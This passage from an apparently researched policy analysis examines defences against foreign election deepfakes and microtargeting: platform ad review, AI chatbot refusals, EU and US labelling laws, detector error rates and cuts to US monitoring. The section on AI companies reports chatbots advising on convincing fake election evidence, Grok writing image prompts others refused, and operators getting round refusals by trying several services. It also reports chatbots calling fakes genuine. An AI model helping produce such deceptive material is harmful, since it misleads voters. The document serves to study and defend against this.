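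The Hungarian group's ads are the closest documented match to the campaign that Dobber and colleagues imagined. They promoted eight AI-generated videos, including a deepfake of the opposition leader Péter Magyar talking incoherently in a straitjacket. The group combined deepfakes of a real politician with paid audience selection, and the only missing element was a foreign actor. Meta's review was particularly weak on AI-generated video. In late November the group released a video of Magyar in a car with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and all six ads for it ran for their full week.

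Google did much better than Meta in Cyprus because it verifies advertisers' identities, whereas Meta asked buyers whether their ads were political and did not check whether the buyers were candidates. One Cypriot candidate kept advertising on Meta after 19 violations. But Google's identity checks may work less well against a foreign government, whose front company would not be on any list of candidates. They also did not stop the Hungarian government, a verified advertiser, from running political messages under non-political labels.

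Platforms removed ads much faster under outside pressure. Meta issued 687 takedown notices in the 30 hours after the researchers met it, 172 times its previous record for a single day. TikTok removed 631 ads within five days of a similar meeting. The platforms could evidently have removed most of these ads earlier. The whole project took two people about a month each. MedDMO's *Ex-post analysis of the Rapid Response System* concludes that direct contact with the platforms and the European Commission worked much faster than the ordinary reporting channels.

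However, the Cypriot method finds only ads that name a candidate or party, so it would have missed most of the Internet Research Agency's ads, which seldom named Clinton or Trump. Some of the ads it did find did not show who had bought them. MedDMO's *Anonymous third-party paid political advertising in the Cyprus 2026 parliamentary elections* describes five anonymous operations that placed more than 450 ads, some with false claims about candidates and polls. Their sponsors could be Cypriot rivals or a foreign state.

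### Refusals by AI companies

An operator who uses a commercial AI service has to get past its rules. In 2026 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, asked the major chatbots for help with fake evidence of election fraud. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, described the results to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. All the chatbots gave general advice on making content convincing. Most refused to write a hundred prompts for image generators, but Elon Musk's chatbot Grok wrote them. Every image tool the researchers then tried produced at least some deceptive material, and one model sometimes produced what another from the same company had refused.

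The test concerned ballots and official documents, so it is only indirect evidence about deepfakes of candidates. It suggests that refusals slow down careless users more than persistent ones, who can try several services and need only one that will produce the deepfake.

AI companies can also obstruct a campaign by looking for misuse and reporting it, as OpenAI did with the Iranian operation. They can read an operator's requests, which often reveal the plan behind the content, whereas a social platform sees only the finished posts. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) urges AI and social media companies to publish such reports regularly, but doing so is voluntary. AI companies also cannot report on an operator who runs an open-source model on a private computer.

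### Labels and detection

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide generative AI must add machine-readable marks to its output, and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must tell people that the material is artificial (CADE, *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*). The duty to disclose deepfakes has applied since 2 August 2026. AI systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to add the marks (European Commission, 2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

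The threat of a fine may influence a European party or a company that sells AI tools in Europe, but a foreign intelligence service has no turnover to fine and will not label its own forgery. Marks added by commercial generators could still expose an operator who uses those generators, though only if someone checks for them. California's AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August 2026, also requires marks in AI images, but Norden points out that it does not require one company's tools to be able to read another's marks.

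Chatbots are a poor substitute for a working standard. When the Brennan Center asked them whether images were AI-generated, they often identified fakes as real photographs, including fakes they had made themselves. Some credited the images to real photographers. Asking a chatbot about a suspicious clip may therefore make a voter more convinced that it is genuine.

Detection software learns from known fakes, so it may be less accurate on videos from a new generator than it was in the laboratory. Even a very accurate detector can wrongly flag many genuine videos, because they far outnumber deepfakes. In a hypothetical example, users upload a million videos, including 1,000 deepfakes, and a detector catches 95 percent of the deepfakes but wrongly flags 1 percent of the genuine videos. It would flag 950 deepfakes and 9,990 genuine videos, so fewer than one in ten flagged videos would be a deepfake.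 A platform that removed every flagged video would delete thousands of genuine ones, and one that sent them all to human reviewers would lose time just before an election.

Detectors also can't establish whether a video is being used to deceive, since a parody and a smear can both contain AI-generated footage, and a genuine clip can carry a false caption. Viewers can't make up for weak software because they do only a little better than guessing at spotting deepfakes. Warning labels remove only part of a deepfake's effect.

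### American law and the free-speech objection

Covert foreign funding of campaigns violates US law, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes. The money typically passes through donations to political committees and to groups that do not reveal their donors. The law lets prosecutors charge a payer they have identified, but does little to help them identify one. It also applies more clearly to ads that attack a candidate than to most of the Russian ads of 2016, which promoted pages about race, religion or immigration.

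No US federal law comparable to the EU's regulation limits the use of personal data to target political ads. The states have concentrated on deepfakes. The R Street Institute (2026), a think tank that favours limited government, counts 26 states with laws on AI in election communications, up from five in 2023. Most require a label on deceptive AI-made material. California went further in 2024 and banned deceptive election deepfakes, but a federal court struck down the ban for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Few of the labelling laws have faced a court challenge.

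The R Street Institute objects to state laws of both kinds. It argues that governments should not regulate false political speech, which other people can answer with the truth. It also credits the public with resisting deepfakes in 2024 by staying sceptical. A practical objection is that a law against false content gives officials, who may themselves be candidates, power over satire and honest mistakes.

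One reply is that people can answer only what they have seen, and only if there is time, so they can't answer dark ads they never see or deepfakes released the night before the vote. This supports ad archives and limits on targeting more than bans on content. Public posts such as the Texas videos did draw quick answers.

State deepfake laws are unlikely to do much against foreign operators. They mainly bind American campaigns and consultants, who can be identified and found and have reputations to protect. The R Street Institute considers the laws too new for anyone to measure whether they deter even those people.

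### Cuts to American monitoring since 2025

Governments can warn the public about a foreign campaign even when they cannot prevent it. The United States built several bodies for this purpose after 2016 and has since dismantled or shrunk them. The Brennan Center, which opposes the cuts, lists these:

- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, lost more than 500 staff, about 30 percent, between January and August 2025. Its director, Tulsi Gabbard, then announced further cuts and reduced the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which tracked foreign disinformation.
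- The FBI closed a task force that investigated foreign deception and shared what it found with states and social media companies.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect election systems, lost about a third of its workforce. The losses reportedly included more than a dozen people who monitored foreign disinformation about elections.
- The State Department closed the Global Engagement Center, which coordinated responses to Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda.

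The administration defended the closures mainly on grounds of free speech. Gabbard and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that these bodies had helped to censor Americans, and Gabbard also called the intelligence centre redundant. The concern has some basis. Foreign operators now pass their stories to real Americans, so an official who alerts a platform to a Russian story may be flagging posts by citizens who believe it and have a right to repeat it. But the government can announce that a video came from Russia without asking anyone to remove it, and the closures weakened its ability to make such announcements.

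The intelligence agencies kept collecting information, but the public learned of their classified assessment of the 2026 midterms from two senior Democrats and the press. The university researchers and private companies that identified the Texas videos lacked access to intercepted messages that might show who gave the orders. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, also reported weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry.

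States have taken over some of the work, and Norden thinks many local officials would now refuse federal help because they no longer trust it. States are strongest at protecting the vote itself. Almost every vote in the country now leaves a paper record, which guards against interference with the count but doesn't stop a false video from misleading voters.

Nobody has measured whether the cuts let more foreign material reach voters in 2026. Public attribution was slow even when a government wanted to make it. Germany made its formal accusation over Storm-1516 about ten months after the election in question.

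### Campaigns that buy no ads

Most of the barriers above apply to advertising, but recent Russian operations have relied on bots and influencers. The table compares three ways to distribute a deepfake.

| Barrier | Paid ad | Secretly paid influencer | Unpaid posts and bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rule on foreign sponsors | Applies, but relies on a declaration | Applies, but the payment is hidden | Does not bind a platform that hosts posts for free |
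| EU limits on targeting | Apply | Little effect, since the influencer's followers chose themselves | Little effect |
| Ad review and ad archives | Apply | Usually bypassed | Bypassed |
| AI companies' refusals | Apply if the operator uses their tools | The same | The same |
| Removal of accounts | Possible | Difficult, because the account is genuine | Possible, but new accounts are cheap |
| Exposure by researchers or journalists | Difficult if few people see the ad | Easier, because the post is public | Easier |

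The EU's regulation covers paid posts but exempts opinions expressed in a personal capacity, so a post by an influencer who hides a payment can look exempt. Liberties, a European civil liberties organisation, found that after the ad bans Hungarian campaigners turned to undeclared ads, proxy pages, coordinated manipulation of algorithms and payments to smaller influencers. Romania cancelled a presidential election over concerns about paid manipulation on TikTok, which had banned political ads years earlier. Carolan reports that the affair helped prompt the European Commission's formal proceedings against TikTok over its enforcement of that ban.

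Removing accounts is therefore the main defense platforms control on these routes. It works only partly, as NATO StratCom COE's test of fake accounts and the surviving copies of the Texas videos showed.

Operators who give up advertising probably reach fewer people, however. The eight AI-generated videos that the Hungarian group advertised drew a median of about 8 million views each, counting repeat viewings, while one that it did not advertise drew 28,000. One unadvertised video is weak evidence, and it may have been less appealing than the others. But Hunyadi and colleagues also found that the nearly 50,000 supporters Fidesz recruited to react to and share its posts only partly made up for the lost ads. A foreign operator who relies on unpaid posts also loses the platform's tools for choosing viewers by age, place or interest. Even ad bans that let some ads through therefore hinder the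 microtargeting in a combined campaign more than the deepfake.
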